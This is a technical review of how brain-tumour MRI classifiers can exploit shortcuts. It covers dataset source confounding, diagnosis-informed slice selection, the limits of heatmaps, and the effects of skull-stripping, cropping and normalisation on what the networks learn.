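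These counts show how well an image's source alone would predict whether it is labelled as a tumour. The rule "no tumour if the image matches Br35H, otherwise tumour" would correctly classify 391 of the 400 no-tumour images and 1,104 of the 1,200 tumour images in the test folder, a balanced accuracy of 94.9%. Asare's matching is loose, but the audit by Duong and colleagues gives a similar result. They linked 4,846 of the 5,400 tumour images to Figshare patients and none of the no-tumour images. The rule "tumour if the image comes from Figshare, otherwise no tumour" would also reach 94.9% across the whole release.

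Other benchmarks are built similarly. *AUCp* (2026) tests methods for detecting abnormal images on a brain dataset. The dataset's 2,000 tumour-free slices come from Br35H and a second collection, and its gliomas and meningiomas come from that second collection and the Figshare set. The confounding is only partial because the second collection supplies both tumour and tumour-free images.

An image's source is a weaker guide to the type of tumour, because all three types come largely from the same places. Source and tumour type may still be partly confounded in the Figshare set. Li and Oluwadare note that patient identifiers beginning with "MR" occur only among the gliomas. If the format of an identifier reflects the hospital or archive that issued it, some gliomas came from a source that supplied no other type of tumour. The public files don't record which of the two hospitals made each image,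 so nobody can use them to check this.

### What file properties alone can predict

A network doesn't receive the name of the collection, so source confounding matters only if the images carry traces of it. Vangala and colleagues measured how strong such traces could be by training a classifier without the pictures. Its inputs were each file's pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and JPEG quantisation tables. These tables control how much detail the compression discards, and they vary with the software that saved the file. The researchers fitted the classifier, a gradient-boosted tree that combines many small decision rules, on the composite's training folder and scored it on the test folder. All the figures below are balanced accuracies.

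| Classifier and input | Tumour or no tumour | All four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree, file properties only | 95.9% | 65.2% |
| Tree, file properties and overall brightness statistics | 96.6% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-50, images | 96.7% | 87.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, images | 98.9% | 95.0% |

In detecting whether a tumour is present, the tree that uses file properties scores within a point of ResNet-50 and three points below the best network in the comparison. Many published brain tumour classifiers use ResNet-50.

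The networks can't have got their scores in the same way, because decoding an image and resizing it to 224 × 224 pixels discards the file size, colour mode and quantisation tables before the network receives it. The 95.9% measures how much information about the diagnosis the source makes available, not how much of it a network uses.

Some traces survive decoding. Asare found 5,014 images of 512 × 512 pixels and 345 of 225 × 225 in the composite. A 225 × 225 image enters the network almost unchanged, including its compression artefacts, while shrinking a 512 × 512 image averages many of them away. Scanners and export programs also differ in the brightness, contrast and framing they give an image. *Image encoded biological and non biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports that simple methods for equalising brightness could not remove site-specific information from brain MRI collected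 at several sites.

Vangala and colleagues overstate their case when they call the file-property score an upper bound on the non-anatomical signal. The pixels may contain source cues that the file properties miss, such as text printed on the image. File size also depends partly on anatomy, because a more detailed picture takes more bytes to store. Still, neither objection is likely to account for a score as high as 95.9%.

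ConvNeXt-T's balanced error for "tumour or no tumour" is 1.1%, about a quarter of the 4.1% obtained from file properties alone, so it must use information that the file properties don't contain. That information could be the appearance of tumours or subtler signs of each image's source. The gap is much wider for telling all four classes apart, at 65.2% for file properties against 95.0% for the network, so the confounding explains less of the networks' performance there. The "tumour or no tumour" result is most in doubt, and it is also where the published figures look most impressive.

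Vangala and colleagues ran the same test on their control collection of children's chest X-rays. In cross-validation within the training images, file properties predicted the label with 99.2% balanced accuracy. On the official test images, balanced accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than chance. The X-ray training data contained a strong shortcut, but the test images didn't share it, so testing would have exposed a network that had learned it. The composite's test folder mixes the sources in different proportions from the training folder but keeps the link between source and diagnosis, so learning that link can still raise a network's test score.

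### Slices chosen by people who knew the diagnosis

Classifiers have another shortcut for telling tumour types apart. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, reached high accuracy in several experiments that supplied no information about the tumour itself. They propose that the remaining information came from the radiologists' selection of two-dimensional slices. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners.

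Papers from the group that collected the Figshare images show how a selection effect could arise. According to *Retrieval of Brain Tumors with Region-Specific Bag-of-Visual-Words Representations*, radiologists consulted each patient's pathology report and then picked the one to fourteen slices that best represented the disease. Huang and colleagues and *Retrieval of Brain Tumors by Adaptive Spatial Pooling and Fisher Vector Representation* (2016) both report that the selection also favoured large tumours. The people who chose which part of the head to include in the dataset therefore already knew where the tumour was, and usually what it was.

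Pituitary tumours grow in or around a small hollow at the base of the skull, so the slice in which one looks largest passes close to that hollow. A horizontal slice at this level often includes the eyes, and a side-view slice lies near the midline of the head. Gliomas can grow in many parts of the brain, and their largest cross-sections are often higher up, at the level of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. A network could learn to label eye-level slices as pituitary tumours, and it would often be right even if the tumour were hidden.

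The slice's level would be an unreliable cue in a complete scan. The scan of a patient with a glioma near the top of the head also includes slices through the eyes and the pituitary gland, and a network that had learned to use the level would classify those slices as pituitary tumours. Unlike the tumour's position, which is good diagnostic evidence, the slice's position is evidence only because someone found the tumour first and chose a slice that shows it, so a classifier that needs this cue can't replace that person.

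Wallis and Buvat report that no other paper using the dataset mentioned the bias. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 37 articles on detecting or reducing shortcuts, and concluded that most machine-learning studies across medical imaging neither test for them nor report them.

### What happens when the tumour is hidden

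Li and Oluwadare measured how well trained networks can predict the diagnosis without seeing the tumour. They took 44 networks from their experiments on the Figshare set and used radiologists' hand-drawn outlines to make test images that showed either only the tumour or only what lay outside it. They also moved the blanked-out area to another part of the image, which helps to separate the effect of hiding the tumour from the effect of blanking out any part of the image. The networks had trained on ordinary slices and had never received the outlines.

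Balanced accuracy was about 80% to 93% with only the tumour's surroundings visible, and 36% to 48% with only the tumour visible. Guessing among the three tumour types would give 33.3%. These figures don't show that the networks ignore the tumour and diagnose from the rest of the head, for reasons that affect the two results differently.

The low score for the tumour alone is weak evidence that the tumour plays no part in classification. In the Figshare test images for which Asare had usable outlines, tumours covered 1.6% of the picture on average, so an image showing only a tumour is about 98% black and unlike anything in the training data. Networks often fail on unfamiliar input even when the useful part is intact. Li and Oluwadare also caution about this.

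The high score on images with the tumour blanked out is more informative, because those images remain close to normal ones, but much of what they show is legitimate evidence of the tumour type. The blank area still shows the tumour's position, size and outline. A blank area beside the skull suggests a meningioma, and one at the skull base suggests a pituitary tumour. Tumours also change the tissue around them. Gliomas often cause swelling, any large tumour can push the midline sideways or squeeze the ventricles, and a meningioma may thicken the neighbouring membrane or bone. Radiologists use all of these signs, and Cheng and colleagues' 2015 classifier deliberately included tissue from around the tumour outline.

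Some of the score may come from less legitimate cues. Some of Li and Oluwadare's 44 networks had trained on other slices from the test patients, and part of the advantage this gave them persisted when the tumour was hidden. The level of the slice also remains visible, along with any trace of the hospital. Li and Oluwadare say that their tests cannot separate the effects of patient identity, scanner, hospital and tumour location. The experiment shows that a network can reach a high score on the Figshare set without the tumour's internal appearance, but not how much of that score would remain on unselected slices.

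Retraining on images with the tumour masked would remove the problem of unfamiliar input, since the network would learn to work with what remained. If the retrained network succeeded, that would show that the images contain other cues to the diagnosis, but not how much an ordinary network relies on them. An ordinary network can also use the tumour, so it might give those cues little weight.

### What happens when the background is hidden

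Asare used both approaches on the composite. He blackened either everything outside an approximate brain mask or everything inside it. He first tested his six main networks, which had trained on whole images, on these images. He then fitted a simple classifier to the output of three networks that had never trained on brain tumour data in this study, leaving their weights unchanged. He fitted this classifier separately for each kind of image, so the one he tested on backgrounds had also trained on them.

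| Training | Whole image | Brain only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six networks, trained on whole images | 94.5–95.6% | 93.2–94.6% | 25.8–39.9% |
| Simple classifiers, trained on the same kind of image as the test | 91.5–93.8% | 90.8–94.4% | 84.1–88.5% |

A classifier trained on backgrounds can therefore use the background alone to identify which of the four classes an image belongs to more than 84% of the time. Networks trained on whole images can't do this, and they lose only about one percentage point of accuracy when the background is removed. Asare reasonably concludes that they rely mainly on the region inside the mask.

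The background score of 84% to 88% reflects more than source cues. Blackening the inside of the mask leaves a silhouette, which shows the viewing direction and roughly the level of the slice. Many of the composite's test images also have a copy in the training folder, whose background would be nearly identical, so repeated images contribute to the score.

The reassuring result also has limits. Software made the mask by smoothing the image, separating bright from dark areas, keeping the largest bright area and filling any holes in it. On many MRI slices this probably selects the whole head, including the scalp and skull, rather than only the brain. More importantly, the source of an image can affect every pixel, and blacking out the background doesn't change the sharpness, contrast or noise inside the head. The shape of the brain may also be a cue, as *An unexpected confounder* found for networks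 that classified scans from different databases.

To look for source information inside the networks, Asare extracted the list of numbers that each one computes just before its final answer, and fitted a simple classifier to predict from them whether a tumour image came from Figshare or SARTAJ. It was right for 82.3% to 86.4% of 860 images, while always answering "Figshare" would have been right for 71.4%. Differences in diagnosis can't explain the improvement on their own. Figshare supplies most of the images in each of the three tumour classes, so someone who knew only the diagnosis would still do best by always answering "Figshare". These numbers therefore contain information about the origin of the images, or about features that differ between the collections, such as the type of MRI sequence. The test doesn't show whether the final layer uses this information to choose a diagnosis.

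Asare's accuracy figures allow a more direct check for one network, EfficientNetV2-M. If it had learned that images from Br35H are healthy, it should label tumours from Br35H as healthy too. Asare matched 96 tumour images in the test folder to that collection. The network classified every no-tumour image correctly, so all 38 of its errors on Br35H images were among those 96. It got 60% of them right, compared with 97% of tumour images from elsewhere. Treating Br35H images as healthy can't fully explain this gap, because the network's scores imply that it labelled only 23 tumour images in the entire test folder "no tumour". At least 73 of the 96 therefore received a tumour label despite their apparent source, and at least 15 of the 38 errors confused one tumour type with another.

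That rules out the simplest form of the shortcut, in which the source alone determines the answer. The source could still tip doubtful cases towards "no tumour". The 96 images are also weak evidence on this point because they include 41 gliomas, some of which could be the SARTAJ images with unreliable labels, since Asare's matching is loose.

### What heatmaps can settle

Papers on brain tumour classifiers often address worries about shortcuts with a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image mattered. The most common method, Grad-CAM, weights each pattern map from a late layer of the network by how strongly a small increase in it would raise the chosen class's score, then adds the maps together and enlarges the result to fit the image. In a typical example, the Radiological Society of North America's *Deep Learning Model Classifies Brain Tumors with Single MRI Scan*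 (2021) reports that a seven-class network was 93.35% accurate on 361 internal test scans and that its attention overlapped with the tumour area for every tumour type.

A map can overlap the tumour just by highlighting a large area, so Asare used a stricter standard on 165 test images that he could align exactly with the expert outlines in the Figshare files. He recorded how often the hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour, and what share of the map's total weight fell there. A map spread evenly over the image would put 1.6% of its weight in the tumour.

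| Network | Hottest point inside tumour | Weight inside tumour | Compared with an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 25.5% | 9.5% | 5.8 times |
| ViT-L/16 | 17.6% | 6.0% | 3.7 times |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 13.9% | 8.5% | 5.3 times |
| Swin-V2-S | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4 times |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.2 times |
| DINOv2-L | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5 times |

These results are for Grad-CAM. Four other methods did no better overall, and none put the hottest point inside the tumour more often than ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny's 25.5%. Yet the same networks correctly classified 98% to nearly 100% of the Figshare test images. Either the networks rely mostly on evidence from outside the tumour, or the heatmaps don't show where the evidence comes from.

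There are good reasons to doubt the heatmaps. In many convolutional networks the late layer has only seven by seven cells. One cell therefore covers 2% of the image, more than the average tumour in this test, so even a perfectly placed map would spill over the tumour's outline. Different methods also give conflicting results for the same network. Asare covered one small patch of the image at a time and recorded how far the probability of the true class fell. On 40 images, the patch that lowered it most was inside the tumour 27.5% of the time for DINOv2-L, the highest rate of the six networks, and only 5% of the time for ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny. The heatmaps supported the opposite conclusion about which of these two networks attends more to tumours.

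Asare tested the Grad-CAM heatmaps by replacing the networks' learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards, and recomputing the maps for 20 images. Maps that reflected only the image itself, for instance its edges, would have stayed the same. Once he had randomised the output layer and the last stage or block before it, the rank correlation between the new and original maps was 0.17 or lower for every network, and it stayed below 0.2 as he randomised deeper. The maps therefore depend on what the networks learned. This is a minimum requirement, and a map that meets it can still be a poor explanation of the network's answer.

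Weight outside the brain is equally hard to interpret. Vangala and colleagues found that about 28% of it fell there on test images with no detected copy in the training set, and they took this as a sign that the networks were picking up on the image's source. But if more than 28% of a typical image lies outside the brain, as seems likely, the maps put more weight on the brain than an even spread would. Asare's finding that three transformer networks put 33% to 42% of their Grad-CAM weight in the outer border of the image needs the same comparison. A frame one tenth of the image wide on every side covers 36% of its area, so those maps may be close to an even spread.

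Better heatmaps wouldn't solve the main difficulty, because they show where a network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. A network that responds to the contrast or sharpness typical of Figshare images could still produce a map centred on the tumour, since the tumour has those properties too. Heatmaps can expose a crude shortcut, such as a printed letter in the corner, but they can't rule out source confounding.

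### Separating the source from the diagnosis

A more promising approach is to change the data so that every class comes from the same place, and the place can't predict the class. *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification* (2026) does this with 8,040 slices from one Turkish hospital. All four classes, including no tumour, come from its routine scans, and all the slices are horizontal T1-weighted images with contrast. This removes the large differences between collections, though differences between the hospital's own scanners or between years could still correlate with the class.

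A stricter test takes normal and tumour slices from the same patients, so that hospital, scanner and patient are the same for both labels. *AUCp* does this in a second experiment, with 828 normal and 1,948 tumour slices from 200 BraTS scans. The level of the slice can still help predict the label, because a patient's normal slices lie above or below the tumour, and slices near the very top of the head are more likely to be normal. A fair comparison would need tumour and normal slices from matching levels.

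Researchers using the existing collections need at least to know where each image came from. BRISC2025, the most carefully labelled descendant of the composite, doesn't provide this. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* notes that the release it used had no field naming the original collection, so its researchers couldn't compare results by source or match the sources when they swapped training images.

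## How do skull-stripping and cropping change what a classifier learns?

Skull-stripping and cropping can remove some shortcuts from a brain image and add others. Skull-stripping software removes the skull, scalp and other tissue outside the brain, and cropping cuts an image down to a region such as the head or the tumour. Both remove background that could identify the collection an image came from. But the edge of the remaining image may cut through a tumour, and a network can learn from the shape of that edge. Few researchers have measured these effects on brain tumour classifiers, so part of the evidence comes from studies of Alzheimer's disease and of programs that outline tumours.

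### What each step removes and what it leaves behind

Before a network receives a scan, software usually changes it in a series of steps called a preprocessing pipeline. The order and number of steps vary, but a full pipeline for a three-dimensional scan looks roughly like this:

| Step | What it removes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reorientation | Differences in which way the head faces | Mirrored or rotated images, if developers treat one source differently |
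| Registration (alignment with another sequence or a standard brain) | Differences in head position, and sometimes in brain size and shape | Blur, black wedges at the border, a warped tumour |
| Bias-field correction | Gradual changes in brightness across the head that come from the scanner | Weaker contrast across a large tumour or area of swelling |
| Skull-stripping | Skull, scalp, eyes and neck | An artificial edge around the brain, a missing piece of tumour |
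| Cropping | Empty background, or everything far from the tumour | A frame whose position and shape depend on the tumour |
| Resizing | Differences in image dimensions | Stretched shapes, blur that reveals the original size |
| Intensity normalisation | Differences in overall brightness and contrast | Healthy tissue whose brightness depends on what else is in the image |

Developers who train on the public four-class collections can't run much of this pipeline, because registration to a standard brain and most skull-stripping programs need a three-dimensional scan, and the collections contain single slices. They have to work with whatever earlier contributors did to each slice, which can differ within one collection. For example, the Kaggle composite contains both mirrored and unmirrored copies of Figshare slices, which must have come through at least two pipelines.

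The amount of background also differs between classes. Majib, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, merged nine public collections and measured the share of each image that was brighter than an automatically chosen threshold. The median share was about 50% for pituitary tumours, 40% for gliomas and meningiomas, and 35% to 37% for images without a tumour. A tight crop around the head should reduce this difference, though a network could still use the level of the slice to tell the classes apart.

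Intensity normalisation can spread evidence of a tumour over the whole image. Cheng and colleagues rescaled each Figshare slice so that its 1st percentile of brightness became 0 and its 99th became 1. To see how this interacts with skull-stripping, suppose the background has a brightness of 0, healthy brain 100, a contrast-enhancing tumour 200 and scalp fat 250.

| Slice | Tissue that sets the top of the scale | Healthy brain after rescaling |
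|---|---|---|
| Whole head, with or without a tumour | Fat (250) | 0.40 |
| Stripped, with a tumour | Tumour (200) | 0.50 |
| Stripped, without a tumour | Healthy brain (100) | 1.00 |

In this example, stripping makes healthy tissue half as bright in a slice with a tumour as in a slice without one. A network could then detect the tumour from any patch of healthy brain, even if someone blacked out the tumour after the rescaling. The effect occurs only if the tumour covers more than 1% of the image, because the rule ignores the brightest 1%. Tumours averaged 1.6% of the image in the Figshare slices that Asare examined, so many would be large enough.

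### Why a tumour makes skull-stripping harder

A skull-stripping program marks every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as brain or not brain, then blackens those that are not brain. Some older programs fit a flexible surface to the edge of the brain, and others compare the scan with templates of healthy brains. *Robust Automatic Whole Brain Extraction on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Ranjbar, Singleton and colleagues, 2020) explains that template methods fail when a large tumour makes the brain look unlike the template. Glioblastomas are also difficult because they often lie close to the edge of the brain.

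Skull-stripping is even harder with meningiomas, because they grow from the membranes that the program is supposed to remove rather than from brain tissue, and some extend through the skull. LaBella, Baid and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge*, examined 1,424 skull-stripped cases. In 1,286 of them (90.3%), at least one voxel of the tumour or its surrounding swelling touched the edge of the stripped image. Meningiomas naturally lie at the edge, so contact doesn't prove that the mask removed part of the tumour, but in any of these cases a small error in the mask could cut into the abnormal area.

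The organisers knew that stripping would remove any part of a tumour outside the skull. According to *The ASNR-MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023* (2023), they kept it for consistency with their other challenges and to stop anyone reconstructing a patient's face. A later challenge removed only the face. According to *Analysis of the 2024 BraTS Meningioma Radiotherapy Planning Automated Segmentation Challenge* (2024), its organisers corrected the masks by hand where the software had removed part of a meningioma and dropped cases where it had removed the whole tumour, as it could with a meningioma at the front of the eye socket. This protects the remaining labels but leaves some of the hardest tumour positions out of the data.

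If nobody makes such corrections, a classifier can train on images labelled "meningioma" in which the tumour is missing. It could learn to identify meningioma by a notch in the brain's edge, which would work only as long as the same program kept making the same mistake.

Published error rates give limited reassurance, because they usually describe the whole brain. The common measure is the Dice score, which compares the program's mask *A* with a reference mask *B*:

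Dice = 2 × (volume in both *A* and *B*) / (volume of *A* + volume of *B*)

A score of 1, or 100%, means perfect agreement. Suppose a reference mask contains 1,400 millilitres, including a meningioma three centimetres across (about 14 millilitres). A program that removes the entire tumour but gets everything else right scores 2 × 1,386 / (1,386 + 1,400), or 99.5%.

The same problem affects scores for the area around the pituitary gland, which lies just below the brain. *Automated pediatric brain tumor imaging assessment tool from CBTN* describes a network trained to keep this area in children with brain tumours. On slices through the area, this network and an older one without that training both had an average Dice score of 0.98. The newer network kept 98% of the reference tissue in these slices, and the older one kept 97%. According to the paper, such differences look smaller because the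 area is small.

Ranjbar and colleagues compared three methods against hand-drawn masks for 30 adults with brain tumours. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of brain voxels that the method kept, and specificity is the share of non-brain voxels that it removed.

| Method | Dice | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBrain, a neural network | 94.5% | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Masks from SPM12, with holes filled | 93.4% | 93.4% | 98.8% |
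| MONSTR, a template method | 91.3% | 88.2% | 98.9% |

MONSTR lost nearly 12% of the brain but kept the tumour regions. Its main errors were at the top and bottom of the head. DeepBrain scored 96.2% on 40 healthy brains, 1.7 points higher than on the tumour patients. The healthy scans came from a different source and were taken without a contrast agent, so tumours may not explain the whole difference.

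More recent comparisons in patients with other conditions also found large differences between programs. *Efficient Brain Extraction of MRI Scans with Mild to Moderate Neuropathology* (2026) reports that MONSTR sometimes removed much of the brainstem, while SynthStrip, a popular neural network, occasionally left membranes attached to the brain. Preprocessing before skull-stripping also affects the results. *Skull stripping tools in pediatric T2-weighted MRI scans* compared seven programs on 199 children's scans, with and without this preprocessing. It raised BET's median Dice score by 0.038 and lowered those of SynthStrip's variants by up to 0.054.

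Even a perfect score would not settle where the brain ends, because some programs keep the fluid around it and others remove it. *MindGrab* warns that reference masks can also reflect the biases of the programs and people that made them, such as a preference for a smooth contour over one that follows the brain's folds. The outline of a stripped image can therefore partly reflect the software used.

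The trace that skull-stripping leaves in an image becomes a shortcut when developers combine collections. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* found that most of the datasets it examined come already stripped, often by different or undocumented programs. The two accounts of the 2023 meningioma challenge even describe different methods, one a deep convolutional network and the other a tool that uses flexible surfaces and brightness thresholds. If a developer combines stripped glioma scans from BraTS with healthy scans from elsewhere that have intact skulls, the presence of a skull identifies the healthy class perfectly. Stripping the healthy scans with another program would hide this cue but could leave a subtler one in the brain's outline.

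### What a network can learn from the brain's outline

The most detailed evidence that stripping creates a shortcut concerns Alzheimer's disease, not tumours. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used 990 T1-weighted scans of 159 patients with the disease and 990 of 201 people without it, matched for age and sex. Each person's scans stayed in one data split, so overlap between the people in the training and test data can't explain the results.

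They first aligned every scan with a standard brain by deformable registration, which can stretch one part of the brain and squeeze another. They then made eight versions of each scan, four with the skull and four without. One version in each group kept its shades of grey. They binarised the other three, turning every voxel above a brightness threshold white and the rest black, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps larger shapes. They trained a small 3D convolutional network on each version up to 30 times, using ten random splits of the data and three starting points, and excluded runs in which training failed. The table shows the average accuracy.

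| Image | Skull kept | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Stripping raised accuracy on the grey images by 10.5 points. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on the brain's volume and shape, especially the contour that stripping had introduced. At the low threshold, a stripped black-and-white scan is little more than a white silhouette of the brain, yet networks trained on these silhouettes still reached 78.1%. Heatmaps for the stripped images also put most of the weight at the boundary of the tissue. These results cast doubt on the common explanation that stripping removes distracting tissue and lets the network concentrate on the diseased brain. *A multi-modal graph-based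 framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* gives that explanation for a smaller gain, from 78.2% to 82.0%, in another MRI classifier.

Their abstract describes accuracy as stable across preprocessing conditions, but it was stable only across some versions. Of the 120 significant differences from the stripped grey images, 100 involved the three unstripped versions with accuracies below 73%. The unstripped version with the high threshold did much better, probably because the threshold turned the fluid around the brain black, which exposed the brain's edge without stripping.

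The brain's outline carries some real information about Alzheimer's, because the disease shrinks the brain and deformable registration doesn't fully undo the shrinkage. The stripping program might also make characteristic errors on shrunken brains, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, higher accuracy after stripping doesn't show that a network has started to use the tissue that doctors care about.

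*An unexpected confounder* proposes using deformable registration to match brain contours, which removes the outline as a cue. Standard pipelines usually align whole heads by shifting, rotating, scaling or slanting them, which leaves differences in brain shape. Once the contours were matched, shape no longer influenced how networks classified scans from different databases. The deformable registration in the Alzheimer's experiment had left a usable outline, so the benefit may depend on how closely the method matches the contours.

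This solution is risky for tumour patients, because forcing the brain into a standard shape would partly erase the shifted midline and squeezed ventricles that can reveal a large tumour, and could also distort the tumour.

In the literature covered here, nobody has repeated the full Alzheimer's experiment with the usual four tumour classes. Asare's result, described earlier, comes closest. Classifiers learned the four classes from backgrounds that still showed a silhouette, although copied images helped them.

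### Why programs that outline tumours seem less affected

In *Negligible effect of brain MRI data preprocessing for tumor segmentation*, Kondrateva, Druzhinina and colleagues (2022) found that most preprocessing steps made little difference to segmentation, the task of outlining a tumour. They trained two types of network on scans of 320 glioma patients from three datasets, using eight preprocessing pipelines. The table gives average Dice scores (multiplied by 100) for nnU-Net, the better of the two networks.

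| Preprocessing | Glioblastoma, before surgery (102 patients) | Glioblastoma, before radiotherapy (180) | Low-grade glioma (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned sequences only | 44 | 36 | 67 |
| Equal voxel size added | 85 | 74 | 70 |
| Equal voxel size and bias-field correction | 82 | 75 | 67 |
| Equal voxel size and skull-stripping | 87 | 76 | 77 |

Making all voxels the same size mattered most. In the radiotherapy dataset, the largest voxels had 53 times the volume of the smallest, so the same filter covered very different amounts of tissue across scans. Bias-field correction, noise removal and brightness matching did not significantly improve nnU-Net's results, and bias-field correction made the outlines significantly worse in one dataset.

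Skull-stripping had more than a "negligible" effect. It added seven points in the smallest dataset and reduced the average error in tumour volume there from 32 to 19 millilitres. In the largest dataset it added two points, and the volume error barely changed (28 against 26 millilitres). Kondrateva and colleagues recommend it mainly for datasets of fewer than 100 patients.

These results don't transfer easily to classification. A segmentation network is trained with a label for every voxel, so it learns where the tumour is. Scan sharpness and the style of the brain outline are the same across the image, so they can't help it decide which voxels to mark. A classifier gets only one label per image, and these features can help it predict that label. All 320 patients had gliomas, so such features couldn't have helped distinguish one diagnosis from another. The skull-stripping program removed no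 part of the outlined tumours, but we can't assume the same for meningiomas.

### What stripping does to tumour classification

Majib and colleagues ran the most direct recent test with the four tumour classes. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from their nine collections left 20,794 images. They built 28 classifiers on features from six networks whose weights they left unchanged. They then tested the classifiers on original images and on images that were both skull-stripped and cropped. The average accuracies were as follows.

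| Test images | Original | Stripped and cropped | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections, 2,080 images | 99.1% | 98.0% | −1.1 |
| Hospital in Dhaka, 682 images | 89.5% | 93.8% | +4.3 |

One would expect this pattern if the skull and background held cues that were helpful within the public collections but misleading at the hospital. Majib and colleagues cautiously suggest this explanation. The error rate on the public images more than doubled, from 0.9% to 2.0%, although the fall in accuracy looks small.

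The gain at the hospital is less certain than an average over 28 classifiers suggests. All 28 use features from the same six networks, so they aren't independent tests. The gain amounts to about 29 images, and the hospital's 40 patients contributed an average of 17 slices each, so better results on two or three patients could account for it. The choice of classifier also affected accuracy more than preprocessing did, with accuracy on the original hospital images ranging from 87.7% to 95.2% across classifiers.

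The experiment also combined skull-stripping with cropping, which makes the brain larger in the frame. The gain may therefore have come from the extra detail or a more consistent scale rather than from removing the skull. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers retrained the classifiers on stripped images. It also doesn't break this comparison down by tumour type, so overall results could have improved even if the classifiers did worse on meningiomas.

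An experiment on dogs shows why accuracy should be broken down by class. *Automated brain extraction for canine magnetic resonance images* reports that skull-stripping, cropping and normalisation together raised accuracy in separating normal from abnormal slices from 66% to 76%. The classifier correctly recognised more normal slices (73% instead of 59%) but slightly fewer abnormal ones (84% instead of 87%). A hospital might not want to miss more abnormal slices in return for higher overall accuracy.

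### What cropping to the tumour adds and removes

Cropping to the tumour removes most of the brain as well as the skull. Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2015, before deep networks became the usual method for the task. They took the hand-drawn tumour outlines in the Figshare set and widened them step by step, with no patient in both the training and test sets. The table gives the accuracy of three ways of describing the pixels in the region.

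| Region | Brightness counts | Pairs of neighbouring pixels | Small image patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour only | 71.4% | 78.2% | 83.5% |
| Tumour with a margin of about 4 mm | 82.3% | 84.8% | 88.2% |
| Tumour with a margin of about 16 mm | 78.7% | 82.4% | 87.3% |

A narrow margin around the tumour helped because it showed what the tumour was touching, such as the skull beside a meningioma. With image patches, the margin reduced mix-ups between meningiomas and pituitary tumours from 266 slices to 155, but increased mix-ups between meningiomas and gliomas from 64 to 101.

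The margin may help a deep network less. All three descriptions counted patterns without recording where in the head they occurred, so the margin was one of the few clues to location. A deep network that receives the whole slice can get the location directly from the image. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whole slices, and researchers since then have seldom compared all three choices (whole image, tumour with margin and tumour alone) while keeping everything else the same.

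Some recent classifiers are still trained on cropped scans. In *Externally validated explainable 3D CNN ensemble model for non-invasive prediction of IDH*, Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict two molecular markers of gliomas. They cropped each scan around the tumour and blackened everything outside its outline. They warn that the outline may let the network learn the tumour's size or shape instead of its molecular type, and recommend tests without outlines. One of their two training collections also used hand-drawn outlines where available and automatic ones otherwise, and the difference between the two kinds could give the network another cue.

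A classifier of this kind needs a tumour outline, which in a clinic must come from a radiologist or a segmentation program. If a program produces the outline, its errors carry over to the classifier. For example, if the program found 95% of tumours and the classifier named 95% of those correctly, the combined system would correctly name only about 90% of all tumours. Published accuracy based on expert outlines doesn't include the segmentation program's errors.

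Cropping around the tumour is a more basic problem in the four-class task, because a healthy brain has no tumour to crop around. The developer needs another rule for the no-tumour images, such as keeping the whole brain or choosing a random patch, and the network can then recognise those images by how they were prepared. Tumour crops make sense for naming a tumour that someone has already found, but they can't fairly test whether a network can find one.

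Cropping and then resizing also removes differences in tumour size. In the Figshare set, where a pixel is 0.49 mm wide, a pituitary tumour one centimetre across spans about 20 pixels and a glioma six centimetres across spans about 122. Enlarging both to 224 pixels makes them the same size, but it magnifies the pituitary tumour 11 times and the glioma less than twice, so the pituitary tumour looks much smoother. A network could infer the original size from the blur, or mistake the blur for the texture of a tumour type. Stretching a rectangular crop into a square also changes the tumour's shape.

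Cropping every image to the same physical size, such as 10 cm by 10 cm, would preserve scale. This requires the pixel size in millimetres, which ordinary JPEGs don't reliably record.

### When training and use follow different pipelines

A network can fail in use because a hospital prepares its images differently, even if the patients are similar. For example, cropping can change the result of z-scoring, a common normalisation method that subtracts an image's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose every tissue pixel has a brightness of 100 and every background pixel 0. If tissue fills half the image, its value after z-scoring is 1. If a looser crop leaves tissue in only a fifth of the image, its value is 2. A network trained on the tighter crop would then receive tissue values twice as high as those in training, although the brain is the same. Normalising with fixed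 constants from ImageNet avoids this problem, but not changes in scale or outline.

Poor crops also cause individual errors. Majib and colleagues reviewed their classifier's mistakes with a neurosurgeon and found that it had labelled four no-tumour images as pituitary tumours. Two of the four were wrongly cropped.

A simple experiment could measure these effects. It should use complete scans, with all classes from the same hospital and different patients in training and testing. Researchers would prepare three versions of each slice: one with the whole head, one stripped by program A, and one stripped by program B. They would then train a set of networks on each version and test every set on all three.

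| Training images | Test: whole head | Test: stripped by A | Test: stripped by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | Ordinary accuracy | Effect of suddenly removing the skull | Same effect with another outline |
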